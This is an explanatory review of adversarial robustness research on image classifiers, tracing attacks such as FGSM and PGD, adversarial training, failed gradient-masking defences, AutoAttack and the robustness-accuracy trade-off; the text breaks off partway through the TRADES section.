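# Why progress on Lp-norm adversarial robustness in image classifiers stalled

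## The problem as it was set, 2013 to 2017

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep returning the right label after someone has deliberately altered the picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice. Ordinary classifiers have almost none. Researchers have published thousands of papers on the problem since 2013, yet in April 2026 the best model on RobustBench, the public leaderboard, still got only about 74% of attacked images right on the standard small-image test, up from 71% in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the best accuracy on the same images without an attack as "about 100%". An explanation of the stall has to start with exactly how researchers defined the problem,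 which they mostly did between 2013 and 2017.

### Two discoveries in 2013

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually rescale these to between 0 and 1. A neural network multiplies the numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sums, typically replacing negative ones with zero. It repeats this operation through many layers. The final layer produces one score per label, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest score.

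Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The direction of adjustment comes from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The same calculation gives the slope with respect to each *pixel value* with little extra computation. An attacker can use that second slope to see which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

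Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned this into a search. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the straight-line size of the change, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to approximate the answer. This worked on every image they tried, for every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a well-known object recogniser of the time, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

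Random noise is far less damaging than changes chosen by the search. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable. Changes chosen by the search reduced accuracy to zero at about a sixteenth of that size.

The errors also carried over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. When they took images altered to fool a network from the first half and scaled the distortion up to 0.1, the images fooled a network from the second half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. So the weakness was not specific to one training run, and an attacker could prepare images using a network they had trained themselves. Szegedy and colleagues could only guess at the cause. They suggested that adversarial examples might be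 extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number.

The other discovery came from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) studied programs that sort harmless files from malicious ones. Its attack follows the gradient of the classifier's "malicious" score downhill, and whenever the altered file is more than a set distance from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the limit. The paper tested this on a detector that judges PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file. Even with this restriction, 5 to 10 additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier (one that adds up weighted inputs). Attackers who lacked the real classifier and trained a stand-in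 on 100 files did nearly as well.

Neural networks looked much more robust in these experiments because the attack got stuck. Their scores were so flat in places that it had no useful gradient to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards typical harmless ones, the attack could continue, which showed that the networks had been vulnerable all along. Other researchers later wasted a great deal of work by mistaking hidden gradients for real defences.

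### A stand-in for "no visible difference"

Biggio and colleagues used their distance limit to represent what an attacker loses by changing an input, and said that the right measure depends on the application. For example, a spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. In image classification, the limit is meant to ensure that the original label stays correct. Without it, an attacker could paint over a horse, and a classifier that stopped answering "horse" would not be making a mistake.

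Researchers were interested in changes to an image that a person would not notice. Nobody had a formula for this, and asking a person millions of times during training was impossible, so they used a norm to measure the size of the change instead. The Lp norm of a change $r$ is $\|r\|_p = (\sum_i |r_i|^p)^{1/p}$, where $r_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value in the image. Two of these norms matter most here. L2 is straight-line distance, and L-infinity, the limit of the formula as $p$ grows, is the largest change to any one value.

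One change to an image can be larger than another in L2 but smaller in L-infinity. In a toy image with four pixel values, changing one value by 8 has size 8 in both norms. Changing all four by 4 has the same L2 size, $\sqrt{4\times 4^2}=8$, but an L-infinity size of 4. The difference is greater in a real image. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour picture by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.74 and an L-infinity size of 0.031, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in both. The single-value change is therefore smaller in L2, but it exceeds an L-infinity limit of 8/255 by a factor of 32, while the shift across the whole picture is within that limit.

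*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the argument for L-infinity. Digital images usually store 8 bits per value, so they discard differences smaller than 1/255. A sensible classifier should not react to changes below the precision of its input, and requiring every value to change by less than that precision is an L-infinity condition. This is a good argument for budgets around 1/255 (the budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make), but not for 8/255, which is eight steps that the file does record. For larger budgets, the field assumed that small changes under the chosen measure do not change the true class, an assumption stated explicitly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019).

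They called the Lp setting "highly limited" and a poor match for real attackers. They defended it on the grounds that a model that fails even here will almost certainly fail against anything more realistic, and that a precisely defined problem allows principled work. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues likewise took L-infinity as the natural choice at the time and left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

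CIFAR-10 and ImageNet became the usual test datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and is small enough for a university group to train on repeatedly. Its customary L-infinity budget is 8/255. ImageNet has over 14 million photographs, but the usual test covers only 1,000 of its categories, with a customary budget of 4/255. The main measure on both is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. Accuracy on the unaltered images is called clean accuracy.

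### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that neural networks were too irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks are too linear, and their argument requires only a little arithmetic.

Suppose a classifier computes a single score, $w^\top x$, by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. Adding a change $\eta$ to $x$ moves the score by $w^\top\eta$. If no input may move by more than $\epsilon$, the score rises most when every input with a positive weight increases by $\epsilon$ and every input with a negative weight decreases by $\epsilon$. Reversing these changes lowers the score most. In either case, the products of the weights and changes all have the same sign, so with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$.

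For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 8/255 to each input, the aligned change moves the score by $3{,}072\times 0.01\times 0.0314\approx 0.96$. If the signs are picked at random, the products mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{3{,}072}\times 0.01\times 0.0314\approx 0.017$. If the score is the log-odds of "cat", a score of 0.5 means 62% confidence in "cat". The random change typically shifts that confidence by less than half a percentage point. The aligned change lowers it to about 39%, enough to change the classifier's answer, although both change every pixel value by the same amount.

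The ratio between the two shifts is $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 here and about 388 for an ImageNet picture cropped to the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. Limiting the largest single change doesn't stop the total from growing with the number of inputs. This is why high-dimensional data such as images are so vulnerable, and why testing with random noise is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

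A simple classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s behaved just as the arithmetic predicts. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits altered this way with a budget of 0.25. (That is a big budget, but MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits easily.)

It is much less clear whether the same account explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and that an attack derived from linearity works on them. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this explanation "currently generally accepted" and offered a rival one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise directly. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version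 should lie in the same linear region of the network. The paper found that they do not, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear explanation holds for linear models, and it is right that many small changes add up, but it cannot be the full explanation for deep networks.

### From one step to many

The attack it inspired outlived the doubts. The fast gradient sign method works out the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

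$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

with $\theta$ for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. It costs one gradient calculation. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, it made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

The attack took so little computation that Goodfellow and colleagues could run it continually during training and train the network on an equal mix of clean and newly attacked images. This was the first practical form of adversarial training. It cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly raised accuracy on clean digits. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate on attacked digits between 86% and 90%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

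A single step takes the slope at the starting image and trusts it all the way to the edge of the budget. That is reasonable when the budget is small and the loss close to straight over the distance. For larger budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle the narrow set of images that those attacks produce and had no robustness at all against an attack that takes several steps. Their multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), goes like this:

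1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Pull any value that has gone outside the budget back to the edge.
4. Repeat from step 2.

A pixel value that starts at 100 with a budget of 8 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103, steps of 2 take it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the third instruction cuts back to 108. If the other pixels have meanwhile changed enough to reverse the slope, the next step takes it down to 106. The one-step attack cannot change direction like this. Biggio and colleagues had used the same basic method in 2013, repeatedly following the gradient and bringing the result back within the limit.

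### Training against the worst case

What Mądry and colleagues added above all was a single formula for the attack and the defence together:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, for a given image and weights, the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss the most. The expectation averages that worst-case loss over all images. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that make the average as low as possible. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and updates the weights to do better on the attacked versions. It has to compute new attacks for the next batch because the network has changed.

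One risk in adversarial training was that a weight update might not improve robustness, because the attacked image depends on the weights being updated. Danskin's theorem says that a small step against the gradient computed at the worst-case image does reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for real networks, but the training loss still fell steadily.

Finding the maximum was the more serious worry, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and a climbing method like PGD can get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost the same height, with no outliers, suggesting that it hardly matters which one the attack finds. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any gradient-based attack, but conceded that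 their search could not rule out an isolated, much higher peak.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported a network that kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attack tested, with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The paper called this "still far from satisfactory" but said larger networks would probably improve it. Very small networks trained against PGD had assigned every image to the same class. The paper explained that a boundary that only separates points can be simple, but one that must also avoid a box around every point has to be much more complicated, and a small network cannot represent it.

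### Why it looked solvable

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach", which was a sensible reading of the evidence at the time. The goal was to raise a single number, a classifier's accuracy under attack on a public set of images. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists these attacks, so the task was to find one by training. People seemed to handle such tiny changes easily, though researchers only tested that belief later. On MNIST, adversarial training had already nearly worked.

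The assumptions about the attacker also made defenses easier to test rigorously. Carlini and colleagues recommended giving the attacker complete knowledge of the model, following the old cryptographic rule that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. An evaluator with that access can compute gradients and automate the search for failures, including ones that ordinary testing misses. In their example, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion, whereas an attacker looks for it deliberately. Mądry and colleagues published their networks and invited everyone to break them. Their CIFAR-10 result held up well, losing only about two points under stronger later tests.

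Nobody could compute the formula's inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so every evaluation used the best available attack instead. An attack that fails to find an error does not prove that there is none, so a robust accuracy measured this way can be too high but never too low. A new defence could score well either by removing the network's errors or by making them harder for PGD to find.

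## Defences that failed under better attacks, 2016 to 2020

Hiding a network's errors proved far easier than removing them. In gradient masking, a defence disrupts the gradient that an attack uses to find errors but leaves the errors in place. Biggio and colleagues encountered this effect in 2013, and over the next seven years many published defences achieved high robust accuracy because of it, usually without their inventors realising.

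### How a network can hide its errors

A classifier usually turns its scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

If the network is almost certain of the correct label, every $p_i$ in this sum is close to zero, so the gradient is too.

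Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". The softmax turns these into 87%, 12% and 2%, and the gradient is large enough to follow. If we multiply all the network's scores by 100, the highest score is still the highest for every image, so the network makes the same mistakes and is no more robust. But the probability of "dog" is now about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The 32-bit numbers that these programs normally use cannot represent anything between zero and about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. PGD therefore doesn't move, and the evaluator records a failed attack.

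Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model that behaved like this. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero. An improved version of PGD that still used cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% it managed on clean images, while better attacks brought it down to 40.22%. (The model's own authors had reported 43.17%, so they had not been fooled.)

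### Defensive distillation

The same thing happened by accident in defensive distillation, one of the most promising early defences. It trains two networks of the same shape. The first learns the task in the usual way, except that the program divides its scores by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. The second learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, with the same division. Once the second network is in use, the program no longer divides its scores. The network learned to produce scores large enough to match those probabilities after division, so without the division they are about $T$ times too large.

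In the original tests, defensive distillation appeared to grow stronger as the temperature rose. The attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made three small changes to a standard attack, one of which was to shrink the distilled network's scores before the softmax. The modified attack produced the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4% of MNIST images. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they introduced three new attacks that succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. They also measured how much distillation enlarged the scores,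 which was why earlier attacks had failed. The absolute values of a network's scores summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with distillation at a temperature of 100. Distillation barely made the new attacks harder, since the average L-infinity change needed on MNIST was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for an undefended network.

The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after the scores had been scaled back down, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The extra evidence for distillation had therefore come from an attack that fails on these networks even when adversarial examples are plentiful and the obvious obstacle, the large scores, has been removed.

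### Nine defences from one conference

Several defences besides distillation also failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Nine were presented, without a mathematical proof, as able to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

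Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel either leaves the row unchanged or flips a digit, so an attack has no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to get its output, but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough to guide the attack, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 80% to 30%.

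Another defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice is a poor guide to the next, so the steps of an ordinary attack keep changing direction. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the defence, had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it, and the cleaning takes so many steps that the gradient vanishes on the way back through them. Athalye and colleagues approximated the cleaning stage and cut accuracy from 46% to 9%.

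Only two defences held up, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a close variant of it. Adding a masking defence to adversarial training did not make it stronger. The thermometer network that ended at 30% accuracy had been adversarially trained, but the same kind of training without the thermometer reached about 47%. The inventors had trained their network against an attack too weak to find its worst errors, so it never learned to resist them.

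Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than a multi-step one;
- an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it;
- an attack with no limit on the change fails on some images;
- random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker.

All five checks are sensible, but those who proposed them said at the time that the list might not catch every case. Researchers still treated passing all five as proof that a defence was free of gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised this practice, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network.

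### Thirteen more in 2020

The obvious remedy was to require adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically against a finished defence using full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that nearly all new defence papers included one by 2020, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them.

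Breaking these defences required no new techniques. For one of them, most of the work was running the original attack properly. The defence combined several networks and trained them to disagree about the wrong labels. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at a budget of 0.01, but that evaluation ran PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps then lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

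Another defence gave each class a binary code and trained a separate network to predict each bit. The paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. True accuracy at that budget cannot exceed 10% on ten equally common classes, because an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The paper had used the same curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. The reported accuracy was too high because an unnecessary sequence of logarithms and exponentials at the end of the calculation made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing it and strengthening the attack reduced accuracy at the usual budget from 57% to under 5%.

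Some defences failed for reasons other than masking. One had a separate detector for each class, and the classifier chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its creators tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can do this by raising *all* the scores together, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised how far its score exceeded the others. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. The defence was simple and its creators had tested it carefully, and Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected it to survive.

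The table gives the results that are easiest to compare. (The thirteen also included a detector of tampered speech recordings and several methods that flag suspicious images instead of classifying them, for which robust accuracy is not the natural measure.)

| Defence | Test and L-infinity budget | Accuracy claimed | After re-test | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
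| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Binary codes for classes | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Networks trained to disagree | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
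| Mixing in other images before classifying | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| One detector per class | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The network scored 43.9% with the defence and 42.5% without it, so almost all of its robustness came from the underlying adversarial training.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". Researchers were at least trying to break their own defences by then, and ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack. But the defences were failing in the same way as those of 2018, including some whose papers had argued at length that gradient masking did not explain their results.

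### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Within weeks, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, an automatic test that became the field's standard. The two positions are compatible because Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence. It needs no tuning, so an author cannot weaken it by choosing bad settings.

AutoAttack runs four attacks. The first is PGD with cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size, so researchers don't have to choose one for each new defence. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving. After each halving, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

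The second attack keeps this search and replaces the loss. In its basic form the new loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat picture with scores of 5, 3 and 1, it equals $-(5-3)/(5-1)=-0.5$. For scores of 500, 300 and 100 it is still −0.5, because the factor of 100 cancels. Inflating the scores, as defensive distillation does, therefore gains a defence nothing. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at nine wrong labels one after another.

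The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces an error, whereas PGD searches for the largest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and can query the model's scores up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

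The four attacks fail on different defences, so the combination works much better than any one of them. On one CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the second and third attacks reduced it to zero. On another, FAB left accuracy at 58.13% and Square Attack at 71.43%, but the two versions of PGD reduced it to about 2% and 0.5%. In either case, an evaluator who relied on one attack could have concluded that the defence was excellent.

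Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that do not use randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. The exception was a model originally tested with an attack that needed far more computation, and the two results differed by 0.03 points. Seven of nine results for randomised defences also fell by more than ten points.

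### What it still misses

A fixed set of attacks will not suit every defence. The k-winners-take-all defence in the table keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss jump abruptly as the image changes. Its inventors intended this to make the gradient useless to attackers. AutoAttack reduced a model of this kind to 18.50% accuracy, and Square Attack caused nearly all of the drop. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of each image and reduced an adversarially trained version to 0.16%. The two groups may not have tested the same trained network, but the gap is too large to ignore.

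*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack result beside the best robustness estimate known from any attack. A stronger attack can therefore correct a score, as later happened with a model called MeanSparse. Defences that clean up images or adapt themselves during use are still especially easy to overrate.

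Evaluators can also still make elementary mistakes. Nicholas Carlini demonstrated one in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, given about four years after AutoAttack came out. It was in the evaluation of a defence published at IEEE S&P, a top computer-security conference. The model classified 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but accuracy rose to 100% when Carlini ran the paper's own attack on a subset of the images, which meant the attack was following the gradient the wrong way. He reversed its direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

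For ordinary adversarially trained models, though, AutoAttack has held up well. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined newer attacks, tuned the combinations on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each model. At the standard L-infinity budgets, the combinations were weaker than AutoAttack by 0.2 points on average. Across all 30 models, they lowered L-infinity scores by at most half a point. They did better on L2, where they lowered scores by 1.5 points on average and reduced one ImageNet model's score from 20.3% to 15.5%. All the new attacks use gradients, so the study cannot rule out gradient masking in defences built to cause it. But it is good evidence that the scores of the leading L-infinity models are close to what any known gradient attack would give.

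### The corrected record

Robustness claims published by 2018 greatly overstated progress. The 80% claimed for thermometer encoding is higher than anything on RobustBench in April 2026. Such claims were still misleading in 2020, when Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%. Seven of the other models had reported better results than that network's published figure but scored lower than it in these tests. The highest claim, 68.7%, fell to 36.45%.

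Bad measurement therefore explains much of the wasted effort. Researchers spent years on defences that did nothing, and those comparing published numbers in 2019 could not tell which ideas deserved further work.

Weak evaluation does not explain why progress has been so slow since 2020. The best of the 25 models, which had used additional training images, did reach 59.53%, some 15 points above the 2017 network. Carlini recalled that the trend looked roughly linear in 2020, and that extending it would have put the record at around 90% by the time of his talk. In April 2026 it was still about 74%. Researchers had a dependable test throughout those years, and nearly all the top models used adversarial training, the one method that had survived every re-evaluation.

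## The loss of ordinary accuracy, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training held up in every re-test, but it makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gave CIFAR-10 results for one network design trained both ways. The network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, so it made more than two and a half times as many mistakes.

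Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether robust classifiers must lose ordinary accuracy. If the patterns that make a classifier accurate also make it fragile, no training method can make it both accurate and robust. If the loss comes from too little data or poor training, it should shrink as methods improve.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. By one of its fitted formulas, the L-infinity change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about a third of the change needed at 60%. A network that can tell similar breeds of dog apart has to react to small differences, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. Still, a correlation across 18 designs cannot show that higher accuracy makes a network easier to fool.

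### A problem where the conflict is provable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both robust and near-perfectly accurate. Each example has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are only weakly correlated with the label. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $3/\sqrt{d}$ times the label and standard deviation 1.

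With $d=10{,}000$, the centre is 0.03 away from zero, so a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the centre at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01. The centre is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

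An attacker with a budget of 0.06, twice the mean of the weak features, can shift every one of them towards the wrong label. This moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and averaging them then gives the right label only 0.13% of the time. The attack hardly changes the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example, so an attacked +1 example with a correct reliable feature is indistinguishable from a clean −1 example with a wrong one. A classifier that labels the attacked example correctly must therefore mislabel the clean one. Clean examples with a wrong reliable feature are 5% of the total, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them.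 It can then be right on at most a fifth of the attacked examples with a correct reliable feature, or 19% of all examples. In general, if the clean error is $\delta$ and the reliable feature is correct with probability $p$, robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

More training data would not remove the conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness, because the conflict is part of the toy problem itself. This result does not show whether photographs are like the toy problem, and the same group went on to look for weak features in real images.

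### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defined a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label $y$, which is +1 or −1, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]>0$. It is robust if the correlation stays positive after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. They claimed that ordinary image collections contain many features that are useful but not robust, and that networks learn them because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

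In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered and relabelled a whole training set. Given a photograph of a dog, for example, a program picked another class, such as "cat", added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network classify the photograph as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the result looks like a mislabelled dog. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

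When the program chose the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original set and 10% for random guessing. On a subset of ImageNet, the result was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for the original training set. The visible content of the new network's training images did not reliably match their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the tiny changes.

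Gabriel Goh objected that the changes might include faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's ear, and found that these could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment largely answers this objection. The program assigned each class to one fixed other class, so that all dogs became "cats". A network that learned from the visible content would call normal dogs "cats" and score badly, but the network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset.

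Ilyas and colleagues also altered photographs until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to each one as it did to an unrelated training image, and then gave the photograph that image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these photographs was somewhat robust, though less so than the adversarially trained network.

Preetum Nakkiran showed that the title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" goes too far, because some adversarial examples are just bugs. He constructed examples that contain no useful features, and a new network cannot learn to classify anything from them. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and kept the narrower claim that useful but fragile features exist and that a network will use them unless its training prevents it.

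A plausible reason for the lost accuracy is that adversarial training stops a network from using signals that predict the label. This does not make the loss inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues described a problem with fragile features in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier still exists. Adversarial training finds that classifier, whereas ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

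### TRADES and the price of each point

A classifier can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already be wrong about the clean image, or it may be right about the clean image but so close to changing its answer that a permitted change tips it over. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, called the shares of images in these two groups the natural error and the boundary error:

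$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy in their own PGD test. Its robust error of 53% was the sum of a 12.7% natural error and a 40.3% boundary error.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

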